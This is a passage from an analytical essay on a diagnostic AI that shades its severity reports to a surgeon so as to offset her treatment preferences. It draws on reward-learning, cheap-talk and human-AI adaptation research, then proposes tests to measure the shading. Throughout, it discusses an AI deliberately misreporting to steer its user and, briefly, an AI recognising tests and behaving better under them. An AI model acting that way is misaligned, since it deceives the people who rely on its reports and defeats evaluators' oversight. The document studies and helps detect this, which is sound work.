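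The size of the region depends on how much more reward the best report gets than the next best. For the patient at 8, the surgeon's true reward is 0 for a report of 8 and −1 for a report of 7 or 9. If the learned reward is off by less than 0.5 for each report, 8 still gets the highest learned reward. This is what Skalse and colleagues mean when they say that identifying the reward exactly is often unnecessary. As the scale gets finer, this difference in reward shrinks to zero because the nearest alternative gets closer to the honest report. On a continuous scale, every value of b̂ has its own best policy.

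*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example of such regions. An agent moves along a line and earns c times its position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so the exact value of c matters only when it is close to zero.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that, in reinforcement learning generally, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if every situation has a single best action under that reward and all nearby ones. Where several actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the policy jump from one to another. Xu also shows that the jump disappears if the designers reward the policy for some randomness (entropy regularisation), as language-model training often does.

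For the surgeon, however, smoothing the jump also means that the AI sometimes misreports at gaps below it. Suppose the AI picks each report with probability proportional to e raised to ten times its learned reward. With a gap of 0.4, it reports 7 for about 12% of patients at 8, whereas an AI that always picked the report with the highest learned reward would report 8 for all of them. With a gap of 0.6, it still reports 8 for about 12%.

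### One estimate used twice

So far we have assumed that the AI knows how the surgeon responds, even when it is wrong about what she wants. This is a strong assumption, and much of the remaining compensation depends on it.

Let b̂ still be the AI's estimate of what she wants to add, and let p be its prediction of what she will add. It aims at s + b̂ and expects a decision of m + p, so it reports

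m = s + b̂ − p.

The user's true b does not appear in the formula. If the AI assumes that she acts on the wishes it has learned, then p = b̂ and it reports s, however wrong its estimate is.

| AI's estimate of what she wants to add | AI's prediction of what she will add | Report for a patient at 8 | Her decision | Her own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
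| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | −0.25 |

In the third row, the AI knows nothing about this surgeon and serves her perfectly. In the last row, the AI has learned her reward exactly but still exaggerates, because it expects her to add too little. A shift therefore occurs only when the two estimates differ, and an error in the learned reward isn't enough to cause one. If the prediction is more accurate than the learned reward, the shift is always in the direction found earlier, down when b̂ is too low and up when it is too high.

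This is the elimination argument applied to the learned reward instead of the true one. If the AI expects the surgeon to respond to an honest report by doing what scores highest under the learned reward, no shaded report can look better to the AI. The result also holds when the AI is unsure of b and considers many values. For each value, a surgeon with that value would reach her own target after an honest report, so the AI has nothing to gain from any other report.

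Whether the two estimates differ depends on the training. Trial and error on real decisions makes them differ most directly, because it keeps the reports that worked with the actual surgeon, as judged by b̂. Swaminathan and Danks have this kind of training in mind when they write that a diagnostic AI would have learned that the doctor "will adjust upwards". Designers can also make the estimates differ by fitting a separate model to records of reports and decisions, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did.

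But if the designers train the AI against a simulated surgeon whose decisions come from the learned reward, the two estimates are the same by construction. They are also the same if the AI estimates her wish as the average of a − m and uses that average for its predictions too.

An AI that starts out honest this way may not stay honest. When b̂ = p = 1.5, it reports 8, expects her to decide on 9.5 and sees her decide on 10. If it treats the difference as evidence of what she wants, both estimates rise toward 2 and its reports remain honest. If it corrects only its prediction, because it attributes the extra half point to a mistake or because the designers have frozen the learned reward, its better prediction leads it to start compensating, and it reports 7.5.

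This gives Swaminathan and Danks a better argument than the one they make. The AI can observe the surgeon's responses but has to infer her wishes, and her decisions alone can't show whether she adds the 2 points on purpose. With more data, its predictions of her responses will keep improving while the reward it learns may stay wrong, so the two estimates will tend to diverge unless the designers force them to be consistent. But an AI that treats everything the surgeon does as what she wants can't correct her real mistakes, such as giving its reports too little weight.

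### Long sequences of decisions

Small errors in the learned reward can add up over a series of decisions. Xu shows that if the reward changes by at most δ at each step, the long-run value of an action under the best policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 per step can add up to 1 point, which might be enough to change which action is best.

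The loss can also be far out of proportion to the error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. In a version of it with the surgeon, an AI manages her schedule. An idle day is worth 0 points, and on each one there is a 1% chance of finding a suitable patient for the next day. That patient first needs a day of tests, which is worth -1. The AI can then book the operation, which is worth 100, or order another day of tests. After the operation, the surgeon is idle again.

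The best policy is to test each patient once and then operate. On average, 100 of every 102 days are idle, one goes to tests and one to an operation, so the surgeon earns 99/102, or 0.97 points a day. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for a day of tests, it assigns 105/102, or 1.03 points a day, to operating after one day of tests and 5 points a day to endless tests. The AI therefore tests its first suitable patient forever. The surgeon's true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible under any policy. Any learned reward above 0.99 for a day of tests would have the same result.

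If the designers had checked the learned reward on data from a well-run schedule, they would have found almost nothing wrong. Tests take up one day in 102, so an error of 6 points on those days averages out to 0.06 a day. The designers can't fix this by demanding a lower average error. If the chance of a suitable patient turning up is 1 in 10,000 and an operation is worth 10,000 points, a reward of just over 1 point for tests is enough to trap the AI. The average error is then about 0.0002 a day, but the surgeon still loses about 2 points a day. A low training error doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may often lead to situations that were rare in the training data.

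A reward model could plausibly make this mistake. People often approve of a step because of what they expect to follow, and the surgeon may prefer tests to an idle day because they lead to an operation. Marklund and colleagues consider a common method that assumes people choose between short sequences by comparing the rewards within them. If people compare single steps and judge them partly by what comes next, the method learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. In the example, compared with an idle day, it would score a day of tests 97 points higher and an operation 99 points higher.

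Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, β, as the weight on long-run value in a learned reward that otherwise equals the true one. They prove that any fixed β above zero, however small, gives the AI the worst policy if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. For β = 0.1, their proof covers goals that are worth more than 900 points and that the AI can start toward on fewer than one day in 30.

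Some evidence comes from video games. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent trained on a learned reward to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that repeatedly has a patient resist a compulsion for a minute but never for longer, because a cured patient would give it no more reward. But their theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

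The AI would order the endless tests for any surgeon, so they don't compensate for anything this one does. But they could give the AI a reason to compensate. If the surgeon would cancel the tests once she knew that the patient was ready, the AI could keep its reward by falsely reporting that he wasn't, in service of a goal that neither she nor the hospital has.

An error outside the training data can also produce compensation without any sequence. Suppose a neural network learns the surgeon's reward from decisions 1 to 3 points above severity and gets all of them right, but wrongly gives its highest reward to decisions 6 points above severity, which were not in its training data. If the AI discovers this while training on her real responses, it will report a patient at 3 as a 7, so that she decides on 9. She loses 16 points by her own reward, and a test on decisions 1 to 3 points above severity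 would still show no error.

Language model researchers know this problem well. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that reward models learn from one set of answers but matter most on the answers that the optimised policy favours. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to answers from the starting policy gives inconsistent estimates once the policy has changed. The paper proposes refitting the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to training examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting would not help much with the surgeon, because it can't supply decisions that she never made.

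The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents rewards as arrows and the achievable policies as a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction of the learned reward, and the policy eventually meets a face. The true reward starts to fall only if the angle between the true and learned rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the perpendicular to that face. In the scheduling example, the faces are angled so that even a small tilt toward tests is enough to make the true reward fall.

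### Updating the reward repeatedly

If a fixed learned reward is dangerous mainly when an AI optimises it for too long, the designers could keep correcting it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) made this case before the work on means and ends. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the AI eventually raises the attributes in its reward at the expense of the others.

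Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The AI's reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. If the AI raises these two together and lowers the other two together, the total climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, below where it started, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under fairly general conditions, any reward that omits something the designer values eventually does harm, and that the harm has no limit if some neglected attribute can fall far enough.

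The remedy is to choose the attributes again as the situation changes. At the start, a little more revenue or engagement quality adds much more to the total than the loss of diversity and well-being subtracts, so a reward that counts only revenue and engagement quality is a good guide. Once all four scores reach 5, there is nothing left to gain, and the designer should stop the AI or change its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee improvement as long as the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and always targets the attributes that currently matter most. If the AI can also hold every other attribute constant, basing each reward on the attribute that matters most and the one that matters least leads to the best possible outcome.

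The surgeon's AI could likewise update b̂ every few weeks, so that an early error doesn't last. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the true state of the world before each update. The surgeon sees only what the AI reports, so she can't correct it until later outcomes show how severe the patient's condition really is.

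## What changes when the user expects a shaded report

A surgeon who compares her AI's reports with what she finds in the operating theatre will eventually notice that her patients are sicker than the reports suggested. She will then stop taking the reports at face value and treat a 7.5 as a sign that the patient may be at 8. An AI that is still learning will find that reporting 7.5 no longer leads to the decision it used to.

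### How much a wary surgeon can learn

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check before acting on them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when an informed speaker and a listener want different decisions and both know it. They looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In every equilibrium, the speaker in effect tells the listener only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

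Exact numbers can't stay credible, because if the surgeon believed them, the AI would gain by shading each one a little, and she would then do better by adding the difference back. A coarse statement is harder to shade. If the AI can say only "below 9" or "9 or above", it must either tell the truth or say something badly wrong, and for most patients it does better by telling the truth.

The remaining gap, e = b − b̂, decides how coarse the statements have to be. Suppose for the moment that severity runs from 0 to 1 and that all values are equally likely. When the surgeon hears an interval, she assumes its midpoint and adds b. A boundary between two intervals is stable only if the AI doesn't care which of the two it names for a patient exactly on the boundary. Working this out shows that each interval must be 4e shorter than the one below it. With N intervals, the lengths therefore add up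 to more than

0 + 4e + 8e + … + 4(N − 1)e = 2N(N − 1)e,

and they have to fit on a scale of length 1, so 2N(N − 1)e < 1.

For the AI trained on the hospital's reward, the gap is 2 points in 10, or e = 0.2. At most two intervals fit. The upper one is 8 points shorter than the lower, so the boundary is at 9. When the AI reports "below 9", the surgeon assumes 4.5 and decides on 6.5. When it reports "9 or above", she assumes 9.5 and decides on 11.5. For a patient at exactly 9, the AI's reward is highest for a decision of 9, and both reports lead to decisions 2.5 points away from that.

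The same calculation for smaller gaps gives the figures below. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the surgeon's decision and the one she would have made if she had known the severity.

| Gap in points | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Typical error of a wary surgeon | Typical error of a face-value surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.3 and 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
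| 0.1 | 7 | 2.6, 4.9, 6.7, 8.1, 9.1 and 9.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Without an AI, her typical error would be 2.9 points, so an AI with a gap of 2 is nearly useless to a surgeon who knows about the gap. If the gap is 2.5 or more, the AI can't credibly tell her anything.

Surprisingly, the last two columns show the wary surgeon doing worse than the trusting one in every row. Her reading of each statement is the best one available given what the AI does in equilibrium, and a surgeon who believed exact numbers would always be tempted to add the gap back. But her strategy and the AI's together destroy information that both could have used.

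The AI loses too. She allows for its shading, so on average she again treats 2 points above severity. By the hospital's measure, the team scores about −10.1 per patient, compared with −4 if the AI reported honestly and she believed it. An AI trained on R_G would therefore do better by its own reward if its designers could commit it to honest reports and convince her that they had.

Reward learning reduces the wary surgeon's error, but slowly. For small gaps, her typical error shrinks with the square root of the gap, so halving the error takes a gap one quarter the size. If the gap comes from noise in her past decisions, shrinking it that much takes sixteen times as many patients. Her typical error is 0.8 points when the AI has learned from 25 patients and 0.4 when it has learned from 400.

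Any positive gap in goals causes some loss on a continuous scale, but a small enough gap causes none on a scale with steps. The threshold is the same as for whole-number reports and a user who takes them at face value. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) note that in a version of cheap talk with equally spaced values, a difference in goals matters only if it exceeds half a step. With whole-number severities and a gap of 0.4, even a wary surgeon can therefore believe every report.

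These figures are also the best case, because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything informative. They also assume that the surgeon knows the size and direction of the gap. Even if she knows her own b, she can't directly observe b̂, which is inside the AI. The client in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* is at the other extreme, weighing advice by how precise she thinks it is without considering what the advisor wants. Most surgeons probably fall somewhere between the two.

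### The signalling game that was meant to prove compensation optimal

Swaminathan and Danks do consider a user who thinks about the AI's motives. A footnote says that compensation is "provably the optimal strategy" in a signalling game, and an appendix gives an example. In the example, the AI is honest or deceptive, and the user starts out 60% sure that it is honest. The AI presents plain data or makes a recommendation, and the user then decides how to respond.

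The example doesn't prove the claim. Its solution includes a probability of 59/37, which is greater than 1, so the solution isn't an equilibrium. With the same payoffs and starting belief, there is an equilibrium in which both kinds of AI present plain data. Their payoffs are 2 and 1, and neither could get more than 0.7 by switching to a recommendation.

In a second equilibrium, both kinds of AI recommend. It holds only if plain data would make the user at least 95% sure that the AI is deceptive. That would be a strange conclusion to draw about an AI that has just shown its data unfiltered, but the definition of equilibrium allows it.

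Swaminathan and Danks also suggest that the 40% chance of deception could rise as the AI learns how well deception works. That may happen with a real system, but their game is played only once and includes no learning.

A more modest claim still holds, which is that a difference in goals gives the AI a reason to shade its reports to a user who doesn't expect it. When she does expect it, whether shading benefits the AI depends on the payoffs and on how she would interpret an honest report. An experiment they cite fits this better than their own example does. Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of robots that could signal to each other about food. Genetically similar robots, which share an evolutionary interest, evolved cooperative signals, while dissimilar ones evolved to signal that they were near food when they weren't.

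### How adjustments can escalate

The equilibrium analysis assumes that both sides have already thought the situation through. Swaminathan and Danks instead describe a process in which a user, Alice, keeps falling short of her goals and tries harder, which makes the AI compensate more. They give no model of this process, but the surgeon's example provides one.

Suppose the AI's estimate is stuck at b̂ = 1.5 while her true b is 2. Let c be what she currently adds to a report. The AI wants a decision of s + b̂, so it reports m = s + b̂ − c, which understates severity by c − b̂. Once she has seen enough outcomes to work out the size of the understatement, she adds it to the 2 points she wanted anyway:

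new c = b + (c − b̂) = c + e.

The amount the user adds grows by the gap each round, as long as each side offsets the other's last adjustment and assumes the other won't adjust again.

| Round | What she adds | AI's report for a patient at 8 | Her decision once the AI has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

After ten rounds, a half-point gap has added up to 5 extra points, while the treatment has hardly changed. She gets the 10 she wants just after she adjusts, then 9.5 again when the AI catches up.

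The understatement does damage because the scale stops at 0. By round ten the AI understates by 5.5 points, so every patient at 5.5 or below gets a report of 0, and the surgeon can no longer tell a mild case from a moderate one. The cheap-talk intervals were also widest at the low end. In both cases, this is because an AI that wants less treatment is least believable when it says that a patient is well.

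Better reward learning slows the loop but doesn't limit how far it goes. With a gap of 2, the AI uses up the whole 10-point scale in 5 adjustments. With a gap of 0.5 it takes 20, and with a gap of 0.1 it takes 100.

One thing that could stop the loop is the AI continuing to learn her reward from the difference between her decision and its report. When she starts adding 2.5, the AI takes the extra half point as part of what she wants and reports an honest 8. She decides on 10.5, later finds out that she overshot, and goes back to adding 2. So the loop continues only if the AI's designers have frozen its learned reward or the AI attributes her new behaviour to error.

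People may also adjust only partially. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models people who start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and partially adapt to it as they watch it. If the surgeon offsets only a fraction φ of the AI's understatement, her extra addition levels off at φe/(1 − φ). For a gap e of 0.5, that's 0.5 points if she offsets half and 4.5 points if she offsets nine tenths.

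A penalty on false reports also works. Suppose the AI loses κ(m − s)² for misreporting, on top of its learned reward, and the surgeon fully offsets the AI's shading. Her extra addition then stops growing at e/κ. With κ = 1, the AI reports 7.5 for the patient at 8, she adds 2.5, and she decides on 10, as she wishes. The report shifts by 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 for a surgeon who takes reports at face value, but the larger shift does her no harm because she corrects for it. The low end of the scale is again an exception, since the AI can't report less than 0.

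If the AI can't misstate severity, the problem mostly goes away. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older line of theory in which speakers may withhold information but not lie. An AI under that rule might stay silent about its sickest patients in the hope that they get less treatment. But the surgeon would take silence as a sign of severe illness, so the AI would do better to report the severity of the least sick patient in that group. The same reasoning applies to the remaining patients, until silence no longer conceals any patient's severity. This depends on the surgeon knowing that the AI has an estimate to withhold.

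Finally, one side may stop adjusting. If the hospital freezes the AI's policy, she learns to add the missing half point and gets her 10 every time. If her habits are fixed and the AI keeps learning, she gets 9.5 every time.

### What learning algorithms do in this game

Calvano and colleagues study cheap talk with a learning algorithm as the speaker. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each situation and mostly sends the messages with the highest estimates. The listener always knows the algorithm's current policy and responds to it as well as possible. They prove that if the speaker's and listener's goals differ by more than half a step, the algorithm never settles on a cheap-talk equilibrium, and therefore never settles at all.

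In simulations with 21 possible values, the algorithm lumped together the values at one end of the scale and kept changing its language for the rest. The simulated speaker wants higher decisions than the listener does, so the pattern is reversed for the surgeon's AI. The AI would give its healthiest patients a single report. For patients at each level above them, it would drift toward the report that had belonged to a lower level. The top report would then fall out of use, except in the AI's occasional random experiments, and the surgeon would come to read it as meaning an average patient. The AI would then start sending it for patients near the middle, and the reports would keep shifting in this way.

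With a fixed set of messages, the loop therefore cycles instead of growing forever. The cycling messages are also surprisingly informative. When the two sides' goals were 0.1 or 0.2 apart on a 0–1 scale (1 or 2 points in the surgeon example), both did better on average than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

This offers little comfort, because the listener in these simulations knows what every message means at every moment, and no surgeon could keep up with a severity score whose meaning rotates. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the listener lags behind the algorithm, the algorithm will overcorrect for behaviour that has already changed, its messages will become more extreme, and communication may break down. That case is closer to the loop in the table. More encouragingly, when they gave messages natural meanings, and either slightly penalised the algorithm for departing from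 them or let some listeners take messages literally, the algorithm kept to those meanings.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let the listener learn by trial and error as well, and the two simulated algorithms instead converged to something close to the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. If that carries over to people who learn gradually, the intervals calculated above are a fair guide to where the surgeon and her AI would end up. But two algorithms that train together for a very long time are a poor model of a surgeon who sees a few hundred patients a year.

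Calvano and colleagues also tested a speaker and listener with identical goals, the case in which compensation is supposed to end. The algorithm captured between 98.0% and 99.7% of the value of full information, falling short even when it started out perfectly honest. The shortfall comes from the algorithm's own experimenting. Because the listener knows that some messages are random, it hedges toward the average, which makes it worthwhile for the algorithm to exaggerate. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always fixed the problem. But when the goals differed, the same slow schedule left the speaker worse off, so designers who aren't sure whether the goals differ can't just choose it by default.

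### Experiments with people and adaptive machines

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) provides some evidence on how people behave when they and a machine adapt to each other. It reports three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar as small as possible. The bar's height was their cost, which depended on their own position and on a number that the machine chose and kept hidden. The machine had its own cost, which was neither opposed to the participant's nor the same.

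The experiments differed in how the machine learned. In the first, it adjusted its number to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. In the second, it estimated how people responded to it and chose its best reply based on that estimate. In the third, it tried slightly different rules for reacting to the person over pairs of 20-second trials and moved toward whichever rule lowered its cost. The table gives the costs calculated from the researchers' formulas at the outcome theory predicts for each method.

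| How the machine behaved | Person's cost at the predicted outcome | Machine's cost at the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its number fixed | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adjusted its number almost instantly | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Modelled the person and replied to the model | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tried out rules and kept what worked | 0.096 | 0 |

People's choices moved toward the predicted outcome in each case, although in the second experiment the change in their positions wasn't statistically significant. With 20 people, finding no difference from the prediction is also rather weak support for it. People benefited when the machine reacted instantly, because they could learn how it would respond to them and steer it toward a better outcome. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also treats the speed of the AI's adaptation as a factor in the game's outcome.

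In the second experiment, the machine accurately modeled how people responded and chose the optimal reply to that model. Because the people were adapting too, the machine ended up worse off and they gained, contrary to the usual worry about machines that model their users.

The third method most resembles the surgeon's AI. The machine never estimated what people were trying to achieve. It only tracked which of its own rules gave it better results, and people who were doing their best in the situation it created ended up at the outcome that was best for the machine. Their cost was a fifth higher than at the outcome where the machine started.

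Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in theory respond by reasoning at the machine's level, the machine could then go a level higher, and so on forever. They saw no sign of this and suggest that neither side had the computing power. I would add that participants had little chance to try, because they couldn't see what the machine was doing and the session lasted less than 15 minutes. A surgeon who can compare the AI's reports with her own findings for years is much better placed to start this escalation.

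### After the surgeon finds out

Swaminathan and Danks expect a user who discovers the compensation to feel betrayed, and perhaps to disregard the AI entirely. If the surgeon ignores the reports and treats everyone as an average patient plus 2 points, she loses 8.3 points per patient by her own reward, compared with the 0.25 she lost from shading with a gap of 0.5.

A partial loss of trust makes the shading worse. Suppose the discovery leads her to give reports half the weight and her prior expectation of 5 the other half. The AI still wants a decision of 9.5 for the patient at 8, but now has to report 10 instead of 7.5 to get it. She had learned to expect understatement, so if the next reports she checks are exaggerated, it's hard to see how she would regain confidence in them.

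The evidence on how people react is indirect. Swaminathan and Danks note that more compensation goes with less trust in human teams, but the people in those studies could see their teammates compensating, whereas an AI's adjustments are easy to miss. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* cites experiments in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and others in which people preferred algorithmic advice. Li and colleagues provide closer evidence, having found that people lost trust in an AI when told that its confidence was miscalibrated. But those participants learned of a flaw, not that the AI had been working toward someone else's goal.

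Swaminathan and Danks also cite a study by Mao and colleagues as evidence that patients may accept, or even value, some deception that benefits them, particularly from an AI doctor. We can't infer much from this about the surgeon, who is deceived for other people's benefit.

Giving the AI her exact reward doesn't repair the damage by itself either. In the escalation formula, a gap of zero stops her addition from growing but doesn't bring it back down. Suppose the designers close the gap after ten rounds, when she is adding 7 points. For the patient at 8, the best decision under both rewards is now a 10, so the AI reports a 3 and she adds 7. When she later finds that the patient was at 8, she concludes that the AI still understates by 5 points and keeps adding 7. The patient gets the treatment she wants every time, but a colleague who reads the 3 on his chart will think he is nearly well.

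## How to measure the compensation that remains

To find out whether its AI still compensates, a hospital has to compare each report with what the same AI would have reported to someone other than the surgeon. It can't tell from the accuracy of the reports. Suppose a patient's true severity is 8. An AI that misreads the scan as a 6 and reports 6 is wrong, but it isn't compensating. An AI that misreads the scan as a 10 and subtracts 2 to restrain the surgeon is compensating, even though its report of 8 is correct. The first AI needs a better model of scans, and the second needs a different reward.

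### The reference user

The reference user shares the AI's goal and takes its reports at face value. Swaminathan and Danks similarly compare the best policy when the human acts optimally for the external goal with the best policy for the actual human. After adaptation, the AI no longer pursues the external goal, so the reference user changes too. For an AI that has learned b̂ = 1.5, the reference user is a surgeon who wants to treat 1.5 points above severity and adds exactly 1.5 to every report.

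A surgeon who adds nothing is the wrong reference, even though she seems neutral. An AI with a frozen target of 1.5 points above severity would exaggerate to her by 1.5 points and understate to the real surgeon by 0.5. The 2-point difference between the two reports doesn't measure how much the AI compensates for either surgeon.

If the tester knows the AI's honest estimate, testing with a range of users is more useful than testing with one. With surgeons who add 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, this AI shifts its estimate by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The shift would be zero for a surgeon who adds 1.5 points, so 1.5 is the target the AI has learned.

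In the simple example, the AI always sends the reference user its honest estimate, so a tester can use that estimate in place of the report she would get. But the report and the estimate can differ. When the form had no room to mention that a patient was frail, the AI reported 7 instead of its honest estimate of 8. It wasn't compensating, because it would have sent the reference user the same 7.

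### Three ways to run the comparison

The most direct test is to give the AI the same patient with different user histories. The tester freezes the AI so that it can't learn during the test, then submits each scan twice in separate sessions, once with the surgeon's history and once with the reference user's. The average difference between the two reports is the compensation. Misreading a scan doesn't distort this measurement, because it affects both reports equally.

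A blank history can't safely stand in for the reference user, because an AI that can't tell its users apart may adjust its reports for the average one. Suppose it subtracts 2 points for a surgeon who it knows adds 2, and 1 point for an unknown surgeon. The test would show a difference of 1 point, which is only half of the compensation.

A history can also contain real information about the patient. If most patients on the surgeon's ward are very ill, a noisy scan from that ward justifies a higher estimate. Both histories therefore have to place the patient on the same ward.

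Personalised systems also tailor their answers in harmless ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt that lets a chat assistant adapt its framing and examples to the user "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives less welcome examples, such as an answer about GDP that mentions that the user is a retired police officer. Neither kind of tailoring has to change a fact, so the tester should compare the severity scores and ignore the tone.

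Compensation is harder to measure when the report is free text, because a report can sway the surgeon by putting the arguments against surgery first, without giving a false number. One way to test for this is to show both versions of the report to readers who know nothing about the surgeon and ask them how severe they think the condition is. An answer may also draw on the user's profile without mentioning it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over time, prompts the model to use what it knows about the user without saying that it has this information.

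A second test compares the report with the AI's own estimate. The tester asks for the patient's severity in a setting where nobody will act on the answer, such as an entry for an archive, and subtracts that answer from the severity reported to the surgeon. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use this method to test whether language models lie. They ask for the model's belief three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and don't count a contradiction as a lie if the model has no consistent belief. They also avoid prompts that could change the belief, such as a claim that new evidence has appeared. Likewise, both requests to the surgeon's AI should contain the same facts about the patient.

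This test may fail because the AI has no honest output to compare with. An AI that learned by trial and error to report 6 for a patient at 8 was never rewarded for reporting 8, so it might write 6 in the archive too, and the test would find no shift. A tester can get around this by inventing patients whose files state their severity. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six categories works this way and needs no questions about belief, because the prompt already contains the facts. But an AI might treat a severity score stated in a file differently from one it has to read off a scan.

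Either test can fail if the AI recognises it and behaves better than usual. Ren and colleagues warn that placeholder names such as "John Doe" can make a prompt look like a test in which the answer won't deceive anyone. The hospital can avoid artificial cases by using real patients. For each patient, a frozen copy of the AI writes a second report, given the reference user's history, and the surgeon sees only the usual report. The AI can still recognise the test from the reference history, so that history should come from a real colleague if there is a suitable one.

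A third test compares the AI before and after it adapts to the surgeon. The designers keep a copy of the version trained on the hospital's reward and run both versions on the same patients. With b̂ = 1.5, the shift should go from −2 to −0.5. But if the new version also trained on better scans, its reports may differ for that reason. A fair control is another copy of the old version, trained for just as long on the same scans but with the old reward.

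This comparison measures how much the shift has changed, not how much remains. If both versions understate every patient by an extra 0.3 points, that error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The shift can also grow when adaptation works, as it did for the patient at 8 whose surgeon gave reports 60% of the weight. Adaptation removes the part of the shift that comes from different goals and leaves the correction for the surgeon's habit of underusing reports.

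### Separating the two sources

With a range of patients, a tester can measure these two parts separately. When the surgeon gives reports a weight of w and gives the rest to her prior expectation μ0, the shift is

m − s = −e/w + ((1 − w)/w)(s − μ0).

Plotted against s − μ0, this is a straight line. Its slope gives the correction for her underuse of reports, and its height at s = μ0 gives the effect of the remaining gap e. For w = 0.75, e = 0.5 and μ0 = 5, the shifts look like this:

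| Severity | Part due to the gap | Part due to her underuse of reports | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67 | −1 | −1.67 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 8 | −0.67 | +1 | +0.33 |

A tester who sees only the last column can calculate w and e from it. The slope is 1/3, so w = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The shift at a severity of 5 is −0.67, so e = 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5.

The average shift can be much less informative. In this example the line crosses zero at a severity of 7, so on a ward where patients average 7, the average shift is zero even though the AI misreports nearly everyone. The tester should fit the line only to severities between 1.75 and 9.25, because outside that range the AI would need to report values below 0 or above 10, which the scale doesn't allow.

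The estimate of the gap depends on what the surgeon expected, but the slope doesn't. If the tester believes μ0 is 7, he reads the line at 7, finds no shift and concludes that the gap is zero. The simplest way to learn the surgeon's expectation is to have her write it down before she sees the report, much as participants in the City Manager Game made a first forecast before they saw any advice.

Other advice the surgeon receives can also distort the estimate of the gap, because the hospital's AI counteracts it, as the advisor does in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. Suppose she always checks a personal AI that has a third of the influence of the hospital's AI and rates each patient one point below the estimate the hospital's AI wants her to reach. The hospital's AI then raises every report by 0.33 points. This shifts the line up without changing its slope, and a tester who didn't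 know about the personal AI would put the gap at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The height of the line doesn't always reflect a difference in goals either. An AI that corrects a half-point mistake produces the same line as one that has misjudged her wishes by half a point. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, distorted advice by multiplying its log-odds by one parameter and adding a constant. With a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and a confidence of 90% becomes 96%. Their participants and the system's designers both wanted correct answers, so any constant in that experiment could only correct for how people use advice, not reflect a difference in goals.

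### How many patients a test needs

Suppose the tester gives one group of patients' scans to the AI with the surgeon's history and another group's with the reference user's. Reports vary within each group with a standard deviation σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² = 15.7σ²/δ²

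patients. With σ = 2, that is about 250 patients per group for a shift of 0.5 and about 1,000 for a shift of 0.25.

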